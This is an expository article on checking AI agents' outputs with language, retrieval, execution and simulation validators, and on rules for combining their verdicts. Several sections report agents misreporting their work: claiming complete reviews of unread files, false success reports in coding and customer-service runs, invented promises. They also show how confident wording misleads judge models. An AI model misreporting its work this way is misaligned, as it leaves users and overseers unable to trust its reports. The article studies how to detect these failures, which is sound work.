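# Combining language, retrieval, execution and simulation checks to validate the outputs of AI agents

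## What it means to check an agent's output with several kinds of validator

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that completes a task in several steps, often using tools such as a search engine or a command line. A validator, which many papers call a verifier, is a separate procedure that judges whether the agent's output is correct or acceptable. It can have a language model read the output, compare the output with outside sources found by search, run it, or simulate its consequences. An ensemble-based validator combines several such checks in the hope that one catches an error that another misses.

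### What an agent hands over

An agent works in a loop. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent errors, describes how the agent plans its next action, carries it out, observes what changed and updates its memory before it plans again. A mistake in an early round can therefore affect all the later ones.

An agent's output depends on its task. A research agent returns an answer or a report, and a coding agent returns changed files. An agent that handles customer requests may change records in another system, for example by issuing a refund or booking a flight. The output can also be a plan, which *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines as the sequence of actions that the agent commits to executing. The paper distinguishes checks before, during and after execution. The timing matters when an action is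 irreversible, because a check after a payment can detect a mistake but not prevent it.

Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world at the end. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

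### Why the agent's own account is not enough

An agent's final response often misrepresents the work it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, that required going through a set of files. They counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, agents left files unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. The first figure is more reliable because the files were counted mechanically from the transcripts, while a language model judged whether responses were misleading. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8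 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents wrote for developers in real work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one case, a developer's program kept failing because database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and wrote that this solved the problem. The claim was false, although the agent had made the edit, because the new code discarded every database command that began with a comment, and all of them did. The developer discovered the error only after restarting the server.

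An agent can also believe a false signal from outside. One test in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) used a forged success message from a shopping site. After submitting a product return, the agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, believed the message and declared the job finished without checking the order status.

One easy remedy is to ask the agent to check its own output. Lin and colleagues call this self-verification and distinguish it from "validator assistance", in which an independent system looks for flaws. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged their own answers to questions about medical images, and their wrong verdicts were mostly approvals of incorrect answers. The odds of a wrong verdict were 56.2 times higher when the answer was incorrect than when it was correct.

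A separate validator can be much more reliable than the agent's own account, at least when it has the records. Yang and colleagues built one on GPT-6 Astra that reads the agent's report alongside the preceding transcript and looks for the patterns of false claim they had catalogued. On 419 reports, its macro-F1, which weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally, was 93.06%. The same model scored about 13 points lower when given the same records but only a plain request to find unfaithful claims.

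### False acceptance and false rejection

A validator can make two kinds of error. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Neither rate means much alone, because a validator that rejects everything is useless but has a false acceptance rate of zero.

The two errors often have different causes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared two validators on 500 answers to mathematics problems. A fixed rule that matched each answer against the known solution accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 correct ones. One of the rejected answers gave a probability as 0.028672 where the rule expected the equal fraction 448/15625. A language model rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. The paper gives these as shares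 of all 500 answers, 16.2% and 33.6%, which understates the rates as defined above. Since at least 81 of the answers were correct, at most 419 were wrong, so the language model's false acceptance rate was at least 40%.

False rejections are easy to overlook because a strict validator looks safe. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write validation programs for 222 agent tasks, then tested the programs on solutions the models had not seen. The programs rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of the invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. Most of the false rejections the team analysed came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. For a banking task, one program rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations left out a harmless look-up.

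### Three uses of a validator

The simplest use of a validator is to accept or reject a single output. A rejected output goes back to the agent or on to a person. In this use, the two error rates determine how much bad work gets through and how much good work somebody has to redo.

In best-of-N selection, the agent produces N candidate outputs and the validator chooses one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how often this succeeds. Take one task, and suppose that each attempt is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The validator accepts a correct attempt with probability t (one minus the false rejection rate) and a wrong one with probability f (the false acceptance rate). The system submits a random candidate from those accepted. Write a = tp for the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s = tp + f(1 − p) for the chance that it is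 accepted at all. Then

success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the success rate can never exceed a / s, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Suppose the agent is right 30% of the time, and the validator accepts 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones. One attempt succeeds 27% of the time and five attempts about 61%, but more attempts can never raise the rate above 66%. Halving the false acceptance rate raises that limit to 79%, while halving the false rejection rate raises it only to 67%. With many candidates, false acceptances therefore reduce success much more than false rejections do. Iyengar shows a similar limit in real data. When a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, makes many attempts at a set of mathematics problems, at least one attempt is correct for 98% of them, but the accuracy of choosing the most common answer stays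 near 43%.

The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives a reward when the validator passes the result, which makes similar behaviour more likely. Validators are also used to select which finished examples enter a training set. Yin and colleagues point out that a faulty validator can repeatedly reward the same violation or discard a valid solution, and the model learns from both errors.

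### The four kinds and the ensemble

Lin and colleagues sort outside validators into five categories. Language-based validators assess the truth or coherence of an output from its text, for example by splitting it into single claims and checking whether each follows from the evidence. Retrieval-based validators use external sources such as search engines. Execution-based validators run the agent's code or plans and evaluate the results. Simulation-based validators test the agent's behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. Ensemble-based validators combine several of the other types.

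Suppose an agent is asked to write a heating-control program for an office building. The program reads the outdoor temperature and the room sensors, then sets the temperature of the water leaving the boiler. The agent also writes a short report stating that the program never sets the water above the manufacturer's limit of 80 °C. A language validator would read the program and the report and judge whether they fit the request and each other. A retrieval validator would find the manufacturer's manual and compare its limit with the one in the report. An execution validator would run the program on test readings, including some from a failed sensor, and check the resulting settings. A simulation validator would connect the program to a model of the building and simulate a cold week to check whether the rooms stay warm and the water stays within the limit.

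Lin and colleagues write in their survey that a growing number of studies "integrate multiple types of validators to improve robustness", and that cross-verification among different approaches offsets the limits of each. They give no measurements and cite only one study, Wu and Cardie's *Reasoning Court*, which they also list as an example of self-verification. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents for scientific research, similarly claims that the most robust agents layer several types of check that catch complementary errors. It names four systems that do so, but doesn't compare any of them to a version with fewer checks. The two surveys are therefore evidence that people in the field expect combining validators to work, but not that it does.

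Weak evidence is also common in related research. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing the safety of agents' plans, and rated the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims at the lowest level of certainty.

The boundaries between the categories are also blurry, especially between execution and simulation. Lin and colleagues use "sandboxed" for simulation, while Ren and colleagues use it for ordinary code runs, and group code runs, physics simulators and database look-ups as "tool-based validation". The line could depend on whether the surroundings react to the program. Feeding the heating program a fixed list of temperatures would then be execution, while running it with a model of the building that warms up or cools down in response would be simulation. Some checks still fall between the two, such as replaying an agent's actions in a test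 copy of a shop's software and then inspecting the database. Execution is the better label here because the software is real and only the customers and orders are made up, but calling it simulation would not be wrong.

### Mixed ensembles and same-kind panels

People use "ensemble" for both mixed ensembles and same-kind panels. A mixed ensemble combines at least two of the four kinds of validator, such as running tests and having a language model read the output. A same-kind panel has several validators of one kind, such as nine language models that vote. The "multi-judge consensus" that Anthropic lists among its grading methods is a same-kind panel. A group of critics that run on one language model with different role instructions is one too, and Ren and colleagues warn that such critics can become an echo chamber because they share the model's biases.

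Results for one do not carry over to the other. Suppose the boiler maker's manual gives a limit of 75 °C. Nine language models that see only the program and the report may well all pass them, because the two agree and 80 °C is a plausible figure. A tenth model adds little, but a validator that opens the manual has information that none of the nine had. Measurements on mathematics problems support this. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers in one set fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

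Validators of different kinds can still make the same mistakes. If a language model misreads the request and then writes the tests, the execution validator checks the output against the misread request. Yin and colleagues saw a version of this when agents tried out their new validators on solutions that rested on the same wrong assumption as the validators. The value of a second validator depends largely on its error correlation with the first, which is the degree to which the two err on the same outputs.

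A test of the claim that mixed ensembles are more robust therefore needs to check whether the ensemble beats its best single member, and whether it still does so on new or harder cases.

Comparing an ensemble with its best member is a stricter test than comparing it with the average of its members. If a test run alone gives the right verdict on 90 outputs in 100, a language model alone on 70, and the two together on 85, the pair beats the average of 80 but does worse than the test run alone. The comparison has to include the rates of both false acceptances and false rejections, since an ensemble that passes an output only when every member passes it can reduce false acceptances simply by rejecting more outputs, good and bad.

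New cases matter because a validator's accuracy varies with the task. Averaged over the models, the validators in VerifierBench accepted 79.2% of valid solutions when the task was to call the right functions, but only 27.7% when it was to leave an application in the right state. Cases also need to get harder as agents improve. On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar confirmed an earlier finding that validators pass a larger share of wrong answers when a more capable model writes them. An ensemble tuned on older agents' mistakes may therefore face subtler mistakes from newer agents.

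## What each kind of validator checks and what it misses

A mixed ensemble can catch only the errors that at least one of its validators can detect, and what a validator can detect depends on the input it receives.

### Language validators

A language validator receives the request, the agent's output and sometimes the transcript. It can judge the output as a whole, but many systems first split the output into individual claims. They may also score the output against a list of criteria, such as "the program handles a failed sensor". The validator returns a verdict, usually with a reason and a confidence score.

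Suppose the report on the heating program says, "While the sensors work, the program never sets the water above the manufacturer's limit of 80 °C." This sentence claims both that the program caps the setting at 80 °C and that 80 °C is the manufacturer's limit. The validator can confirm the first claim by finding the cap in the code, but it should mark the second as unsupported, because the code and the report only repeat the same number.

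Splitting a claim into parts can change its meaning. If the validator drops "while the sensors work", it tests a stronger claim than the agent made. Such errors seem fairly rare. A hand check of 120 passages in *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates long answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 (9%), most of them minor. Splitting too little is also risky. The validator in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) tended to accept statements with several parts on evidence for only some of them. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improved accuracy when each part had its own matching evidence and the verdicts on the parts were reliable. Otherwise it could leave accuracy unchanged or reduce it.

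*The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a subtler error, in which evidence accompanies a claim without supporting it. For example, a line of code that limits the water to 80 °C supports the report only if every setting passes through that line.

Language validators also tend to overrate confidently worded outputs. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents that handled customer requests in simulated airline, retail and telecom services. Of 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with a false claim of success, such as a refund that did not exist in the database. Advani tested how well five language models could tell false successes from real ones, using AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. No combination of model and instructions exceeded 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5, even when the judge had the full task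 specification. Runs with phrases that asserted success received completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not they had succeeded.

The limit of 0.65 is probably out of date, because newer models outperform the judges tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Advani trained a simple classifier on labelled runs, and it reached 0.83 from word frequencies alone, which suggests the transcripts contained useful signs the judges missed. Yang and colleagues' newer validator also did much better on the related task of checking coding agents' reports.

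Some errors don't change the text that the validator receives. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six fault types left the agent's final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter model that read only the request and the reply flagged runs with these faults no more often than the matching correct runs, at rates of 34% to 76% depending on the fault type, so it had not detected the faults.

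When the same model read every step, with instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. When it read the full record but was told to judge only the reply, it caught many of the faults but not all, so the instructions mattered as well as the record. The step-by-step validator caught only 9 of 50 faults of another type, which added an invented promise to the reply. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters flagged nearly every fault but also every correct run, so its flags were useless for telling them apart. Agents' own mistakes are probably a different mix from these artificial faults.

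The validator often doesn't get the full record of an agent's run. A system may summarise old steps to save space, or pass part of the job to a second agent whose work the validator can't see. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, took runs that a language validator had judged correctly and hid part of the record. Replacing several small steps with one summary action made 31.0% of the correct verdicts wrong or unusable. Hiding a second agent's work did the same to 30.9% of them, and removing older history to 20.3%.

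Restoring the missing steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. The validator would have recovered some of these by judging the same view again, but recovery was best with the exact original steps. When validators failed, those told to judge directly tended to give wrong verdicts, while those told to identify their evidence first more often gave no verdict. A missing verdict is usually safer because someone can then review the case.

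*Catching One in Five* (2026), which covers agents that handle real customers' transactions, distinguishes defects within one conversation turn from those that depend on earlier turns. A validator that scores each turn separately cannot detect a conflict between turns. For the heating program, a validator that checks only the last exchange could miss a conflict with the building manager's earlier remark that one wing has no radiators.

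### Retrieval validators

A retrieval validator checks whether a collection of sources supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. The collection can be the open web, a fixed archive or only the pages that the agent cited. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into four operations. The system fetches passages that match a query, decides whether to search again, selects a few passages for a language model to read, and has the model compare them with the claim. Fixed rules may then check the verdict, for example by requiring at least one supporting passage for a verdict of "supported".

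For the heating program, the validator would have to check the claim that the boiler's limit is 80 °C. A query with only the maker's name may return the manual for another boiler. The right manual may use the term "maximum flow temperature", which the agent's report does not use. It may also give 75 °C for continuous operation and 85 °C for short peaks. The instructions for a citation checker in *CompareDR* (2026) cover several such problems. Under these instructions, figures for different operating conditions do not establish a contradiction, a source that supports one part of a claim gives only partial support, and a failure to fetch a page is not evidence against the claim.

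Retrieval validators can be accurate when a fixed, trustworthy collection contains the answer. The one in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) judged 95.2% of claims correctly on FEVER, a test set built from Wikipedia, and 87.3% on SciFact-Open, which uses scientific abstracts. However, the validator did not have to distinguish contradicted claims from claims without enough evidence, which made the task easier.

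The hard part of a retrieval check is often finding the evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues checked 293 claims twice with the same small language model, first against small stores that contained the known evidence and then against the full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the test set. Letting the system generate follow-up questions and search again did not recover the loss.

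Validators also make mistakes when they have the evidence. With the small stores, one search returned all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle, and in 33 of these cases the model had all the evidence it needed. In 15 of those 33 cases the model itself gave no definite verdict, and in the other 18 the rules overturned a definite one. More searching would not have fixed one such error, on the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model's written reasoning correctly rejected the claim, but its verdict field read "supported". A rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was still wrong.

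Claims in a long research report are harder to check than single sentences about Wikipedia topics, because they often draw on several papers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrieval validator that searches for documents and then asks detailed questions about each one. On claims from agents' research reports, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, an older system that compares claims with short search snippets.

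The correct labels for such claims are uncertain. Experts working alone on reports in their own fields classified only 60.8% of hidden test claims correctly. Huang and colleagues then had agents dispute the labels and the experts rule on each dispute, which raised the experts' accuracy to 90.9% over four rounds. This process probably makes the labels much better, but it may also favour validators that resemble the agents in the disputes, so the lead over SAFE could be somewhat overstated.

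A claim can also match its source and still be false. Huang and colleagues point out that the source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. For example, an old edition of the boiler manual might give a limit of 80 °C and a later edition 75 °C. If the agent cites the old edition, a validator that opens only that citation would confirm the 80 °C limit. A validator that finds both editions has to work out which applies.

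Checking citations alone can also produce the opposite error, rejecting a claim that is true. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10% to 20% of the claims in AI-written investment reports could not be verified from their citations. One report stated that the UK competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the cited page gave the date as 3 November. Another gave the correct price for a company takeover but cited a page that had never existed. A validator that only checks citations would reject both claims. It would have to search other sources to confirm the takeover price.

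Outside sources rarely cover what the agent has just done. For example, a manual cannot show that the new program handles a failed sensor, and a web search cannot establish whether a particular customer received a refund.

### Execution validators

An execution validator receives something a computer can run or inspect, such as a program, a set of changed files or the database the agent worked on. It also needs a specification of the expected result. For a program, the validator typically sets up a clean environment, runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. For a task in an existing application, it can instead read the state the agent left behind. Each check passes or fails, and the output usually passes only if every check does.

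The heating program's tests could include an outdoor temperature of −15 °C and a sensor that returns no reading. They would reveal a crash that a language validator might overlook. But if whoever wrote the tests copied the limit of 80 °C from the agent's report, a setting of 78 °C passes even when the manual's limit is 75 °C. A test can also be too strict. For example, it might accept only 60 °C after a sensor failure when the request was for any safe setting.

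Reading the final state works well when success depends on details that are hard to see. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 tasks across 33 desktop applications, with hard-coded checks that read files, databases and settings directly. In one task, the agent must add sales commissions to a spreadsheet. The checks include whether a certain cell contains a formula of the right type and whether that formula gives the right rate.

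The hard-coded checks gave the same verdict as human annotators on 113 of 120 sampled tasks. A language model given the agent's actions and selected screenshots matched the annotators on 95. The gap was smaller on individual criteria (97.3% agreement against 92.2%), but a task has about seven criteria, and one wrong judgement can change the verdict on the whole task. Many of the language model's errors came from relying on screenshots. If an agent types two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screenshot looks almost right. In tasks that use a command line, the decisive error message may have scrolled off the screen.

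The sample favoured the hard-coded checks in one respect, because Wei and colleagues had excluded 17 tasks from the benchmark that code could not fully check. For instance, a program can confirm that a diagram contains an arrow but may be unable to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the right boxes. A language model that can view images is better suited to checking that.

The hard-coded checks also needed repairs. In 450 trial runs, Wei and colleagues compared the checks with a language model's verdicts and traced disagreements to faulty checks in 76 cases, 68 of which the system then repaired. One check for a photo application searched the wrong database for tags, so the validator marked four criteria as failed when the agent had met them. Before these repairs, the checks agreed with the human annotators on 85.2% of the comparison tasks, compared with 79.2% for the language model. The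 checks' lead was much larger after the repairs.

Yin and colleagues found with VerifierBench that agents that write their own checks tend to make them too strict. The benchmark's 4,993 hidden test solutions include 1,344 correct variants that differ from the reference solution in presentation, implementation or path. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score in the main comparison, wrote programs that rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones. Programs that resist cheating can also be too strict. On tasks about the state of an application, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs rejected all the solutions designed to fool them but accepted only 23.0% of the valid ones.

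Yin and colleagues examined 16 programs that imposed conditions the task did not require. For an online-shop task, one program had to recognise three office items, but its keyword list left out headphones, so it counted only two and rejected all nine valid solutions.

The agents tested these programs before submitting them but did not find the problem. In eight cases, they tested only solutions that the unnecessary condition allowed. One agent repaired its program until every test gave the intended result, but all its correct examples changed the same source file, so the tests did not expose that the program rejected valid fixes in certain other files. More correct examples that changed the same file would not have helped, and neither would more wrong solutions, since a program that rejects too much passes those tests easily.

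In the other eight cases, the agent submitted its program even though no supposedly correct solution had passed it. This may be partly because each agent had only 20 runs per task to explore the environment and test its program. With more reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used all 20 runs on 77 of 127 tasks, up from 4, but its overall score barely changed. A better procedure would reserve some runs to test the finished program on correct solutions that differ in ways the task permits.

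Published benchmarks also contain faulty checks. Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their 267 candidate tasks because of errors in the original material. In 35 of the 45, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes, so it could accept untested work.

A check can also run without errors but test for the wrong thing. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 945 tasks with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In 360 of them (38%), the stored answer key contradicted the request. The software that generated the tasks had often drawn one random value for the request and another for the key, so a request for a five-day forecast could be paired with a key for a three-day forecast. The agents' accuracy was 27.5% when scored against the stored keys and 46.8% when scored against keys derived from the requests.

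Checks of the final state also don't show how the agent reached it. In Mohammadi's experiment, 175 of the 300 faults still led to the correct refund or the correct referral to a human, so a check of this result alone would have passed all 175. A program that applied rules to the record of actions did better. It caught every fault of four types, but it missed every invented promise and every case in which the agent repeated a look-up instead of reading the policy, because no rule covered these faults.

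### Simulation validators

A simulation validator receives a plan or a series of actions and works out what would happen. It needs an initial state, a model of how each action changes the state, and a pass condition. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use the standard definition from automated planning. Write s₀ for the initial state and γ(s, a) for the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. If the rules forbid an action in some state, γ is undefined there. For a plan with actions a₁ to a_T, the simulator computes each new state from the previous one:

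s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t).

A plan is executable if every action is allowed when the agent takes it. It is valid if the last state also meets the goal.

Checking every action matters because an agent can break a rule and still reach a correct result. In one set of tasks, the agent distributes work among servers and must never assign work to a full one. A check of the final state would miss an overload if the agent later moved the work elsewhere, but the simulator stops at the forbidden assignment. Forbidden actions ended most of the failed attempts when agents acted step by step.

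For the heating program, the state includes the weather, the water temperature and the temperature of each room. The action is the program's water setting, and a model of the building computes the next room temperatures. The pass condition has to hold throughout the working hours of the simulated week, because checking only the final state would miss rooms that were too cold earlier in the week. The simulation could reveal that the program starts heating too late each morning, even though its response to each reading looks reasonable.

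A simulator can also compute the result the agent should have obtained. Gurram's validator recomputes the results of tool calls and checks the agent's answer against them. To test it, Gurram changed one detail in the agent's first tool call, for example by replacing London with Manchester, and compared runs of the same tasks with and without the change. The validator measured a rise of 22.0 percentage points in the error rate, while a panel of three language models measured only 2.5 points on the same runs. The panel had to compare each answer with a vague description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so the gap reflects the value of the recomputed data more than the models' ability to judge.

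The main weakness of simulation is that the model may differ from reality. Suppose the outdoor temperature is −9 °C and the program's water setting lets the radiators deliver 150 kW. In the simulator, the building loses 5 kW for each degree that the indoor temperature exceeds the outdoor temperature. The rooms settle where heat loss equals heat supply, which is 150 / 5 = 30 degrees above the outdoor temperature, or 21 °C. If the real building loses 5.5 kW per degree, the rooms settle only about 27 degrees above it, at 18 °C. With a pass condition of 20 °C, the simulator passes a program that leaves the real rooms too cold. A model that overestimates heat loss could instead reject a good program.

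Adding more detail can reduce this problem but makes the rules harder to write down and check. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues give up realism so that they can check every action. Simulators can also have software bugs. In Gurram's tests, agents running at the same time shared one calendar, so one agent's actions could change the result of another's calendar request.

In a small pilot, Gurram also had four OpenAI models each attempt the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones. Agents gave a confident answer without any successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real tools, a difference that could easily be chance. For GPT-4.1 alone, however, the rate was 8.8 percentage points lower with real tools. The pilot provides some evidence that agents behave similarly in both settings, but it did not measure how often a simulation validator passes work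 that fails in reality.

### Where the four kinds overlap and where they all fail

The four kinds of validator miss different errors, which is the main reason to combine them. A search that finds the current manual can reveal a wrong boiler limit, and a test can reveal a crash in the new heating program that the search would miss. A simulation can show how the rooms cool overnight, which neither the search nor the test shows.

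All four kinds of validator can miss the same error when the agent has misunderstood the task. Suppose the building manager asks for "heating from 8 am" and means that the rooms should be warm when staff arrive at 8. The agent writes a program that switches the boiler on at 8. A language validator may misread the request in the same way. A search confirms the boiler's limit, which is irrelevant to the mistake. A test confirms that the boiler starts at 8, and the program passes a simulation if the rooms only have to be warm by 10.

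Lin and colleagues attribute such misunderstandings partly to vague or incomplete requests and suggest that agents ask the user for clarification. If the request is clear and the agent misread it, a validator can still catch the error, but only if it takes its criteria from the request rather than from the agent's plan or report. If the request is ambiguous, additional validators may all adopt the most obvious interpretation.

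In the following table, "yes" means that a validator can detect the error if it has the right inputs, not that it always will.

| Error | Language | Retrieval | Execution | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent claims an action that it never took | Yes, with the full record, but confident wording can mislead it | No | Yes, by reading the final state | Yes, if it replays the actions |
| The output contains a wrong outside fact, such as the boiler's limit | Only if the model knows the fact | Yes, with a current source | Only if the check has the correct value | Only if the model of the environment has the correct value |
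| The program crashes or computes a wrong value | Sometimes, by reading the code | No | Yes, for the inputs it tests | Yes, if the situation occurs in the simulation |
| The agent breaks a rule but reaches the right result | Yes, if it sees every step | It can find the rule but not the violation | Not from the final state; yes, with rules for the record of actions | Yes, if the model includes the rule |
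| The reply contains an invented promise | Sometimes | Yes, if a published policy covers it | Only with a check that reads the reply | No |
| A diagram or page looks wrong | Yes, if it can view images | No | Only in part | No |
| Harm develops over time, such as rooms that cool overnight | Rarely | No | Not with fixed inputs | Yes, if the model is close enough to reality |
| The agent misunderstood the task | Only if it interprets the request correctly | Rarely | Not if the tests share the misunderstanding | Not if the pass condition shares the misunderstanding |

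## Rules for combining several verdicts

When validators disagree about an output, an ensemble needs a rule that turns their verdicts into one decision. In the example below, an ensemble of the same two validators accepts either 4% or 36% of wrong outputs, depending on the rule.

### Requiring all, any or most validators to pass

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are correct and 400 are wrong. Each validator accepts 20% of the wrong outputs and rejects 10% of the correct ones. Suppose also that the validators' errors are independent within each group, so one validator's error on an output doesn't make another's more or less likely. Real validators share some errors, so voting helps less than this example suggests.

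A single validator accepts 540 correct outputs and 80 wrong ones, so 87.1% of the outputs it accepts are correct. If two validators must both pass an output, they accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of wrong outputs and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of correct ones, so the false rejection rate rises to 19%. If a pass from either validator is enough, the false acceptance rate is 1 − 0.8² = 36% and the false rejection rate is 0.1² = 1%.

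Under a majority vote of three, a wrong output passes if two or all three validators err, which gives 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%. The same calculation for correct outputs gives a false rejection rate of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

| Rule | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
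| One validator | 20% | 10% | 540 | 80 | 87.1% |
| Both of two | 4% | 19% | 486 | 16 | 96.8% |
| Either of two | 36% | 1% | 594 | 144 | 80.5% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 583 | 42 | 93.3% |
| All of three | 0.8% | 27.1% | 437 | 3 | 99.3% |

With two validators, requiring both to pass an output produces 130 wrong verdicts in total, and requiring only one to pass it produces 150, compared with 140 for a single validator. Both rules mostly exchange one kind of error for the other. Taking the majority verdict of three validators reduces both kinds of error and produces only about 58 wrong verdicts.

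Requiring every validator to pass suits tasks where a false acceptance would do serious harm, such as making an irreversible payment. It also suits validators that check separate requirements, as the members of a mixed ensemble often do. If the heating program crashes when a sensor fails, it is wrong even if its temperature limit matches the manual and its report reads well. A majority vote would still accept it, because the retrieval and language validators would pass it and only the test would fail. Majority voting makes sense only when the validators check the same requirement.

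Requiring an output to pass every check makes false rejections accumulate. Six independent checks that each reject 10% of correct outputs would together reject 47% of them. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) therefore searches for a small set of Python checks that accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. A language model writes several initial sets, then examines wrong verdicts for loopholes and overly strict conditions and edits the checks. The search favours sets with a high F1 score, which falls when the checks accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones, and subtracts a penalty for each additional check. The final sets contain one to six checks.

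When GPT-5.4 wrote the checks, refining them raised F1 on a set of function-calling tasks from 30.1 to 85.1, but this was measured on the same labelled outputs that guided the search. On another model's outputs for the same tasks, the initial and final sets of checks both scored 49.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks transferred much better, with F1 on the other model's outputs rising from 23.7 to 74.3. The experiment supports refining a set of checks, but it doesn't test whether to mix different kinds, because all the checks are programs and the final set is compared with the initial one.

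Accepting an output that passes any one validator is useful when each validator recognises only some forms of a correct answer. For example, a rule that converts fractions to decimals could accept correct mathematics answers that a stricter matching rule rejects. If the second validator is a language model, it may recognise many more correct answers but also accept wrong ones. Because one pass is enough, the ensemble's false acceptance rate is at least as high as that of its most lenient validator.

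Majority voting can also make matters worse. Iyengar derives the exact condition. Let t and f again be one validator's acceptance rates for correct and wrong outputs, and T and F the majority's. Voting lowers the share of accepted outputs that are correct if

F / f > T / t.

In the example above, voting helps because F / f (0.104 / 0.2 = 0.52) is less than T / t (0.972 / 0.9 = 1.08). If wrong outputs are plausible enough that each validator accepts 70% of them, the majority accepts 78.4%. F / f rises to 1.12, and the share of accepted outputs that are correct falls slightly, from 65.9% to 65.0%. Voting amplifies the verdict that most validators tend to give, even when it is wrong. Iyengar found that real language validators met the condition for voting to help on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

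### Running checks in sequence

If every validator must pass an output, their order doesn't affect the final verdict, so the system can run cheap checks first and stop at the first rejection to save money. Suppose one check costs 1 cent per output and another 20 cents, with the error rates from the example. The cheap check rejects 380 of the 1,000 outputs, so the expensive one examines only 620. The total cost is $134, compared with $206 in the opposite order and $210 for running both checks on everything.

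When an output must pass every check, the better first check is the one that uses fewer resources per rejection, calculated as the resources needed to run it divided by its chance of rejecting an output. A check that uses few resources but almost never rejects anything saves little. If any single pass is enough, the system can stop at the first acceptance, and the calculation uses the chance of acceptance instead.

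*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends five levels of checks for coding agents, in this order: exact comparisons with an expected result, fixed rules about the text, tests and deployment, a language model, and a person's approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to use a deterministic check, one that always gives the same verdict on the same output, wherever one exists, and to reserve language models for criteria such as clear documentation. The guide also warns that a loop is only as trustworthy as its least reliable check. This is too pessimistic when every check must pass, because adding an unreliable check can then cause good work to be rejected but can't let more bad work through. The warning is much better suited to ensembles that accept an output when any single check passes.

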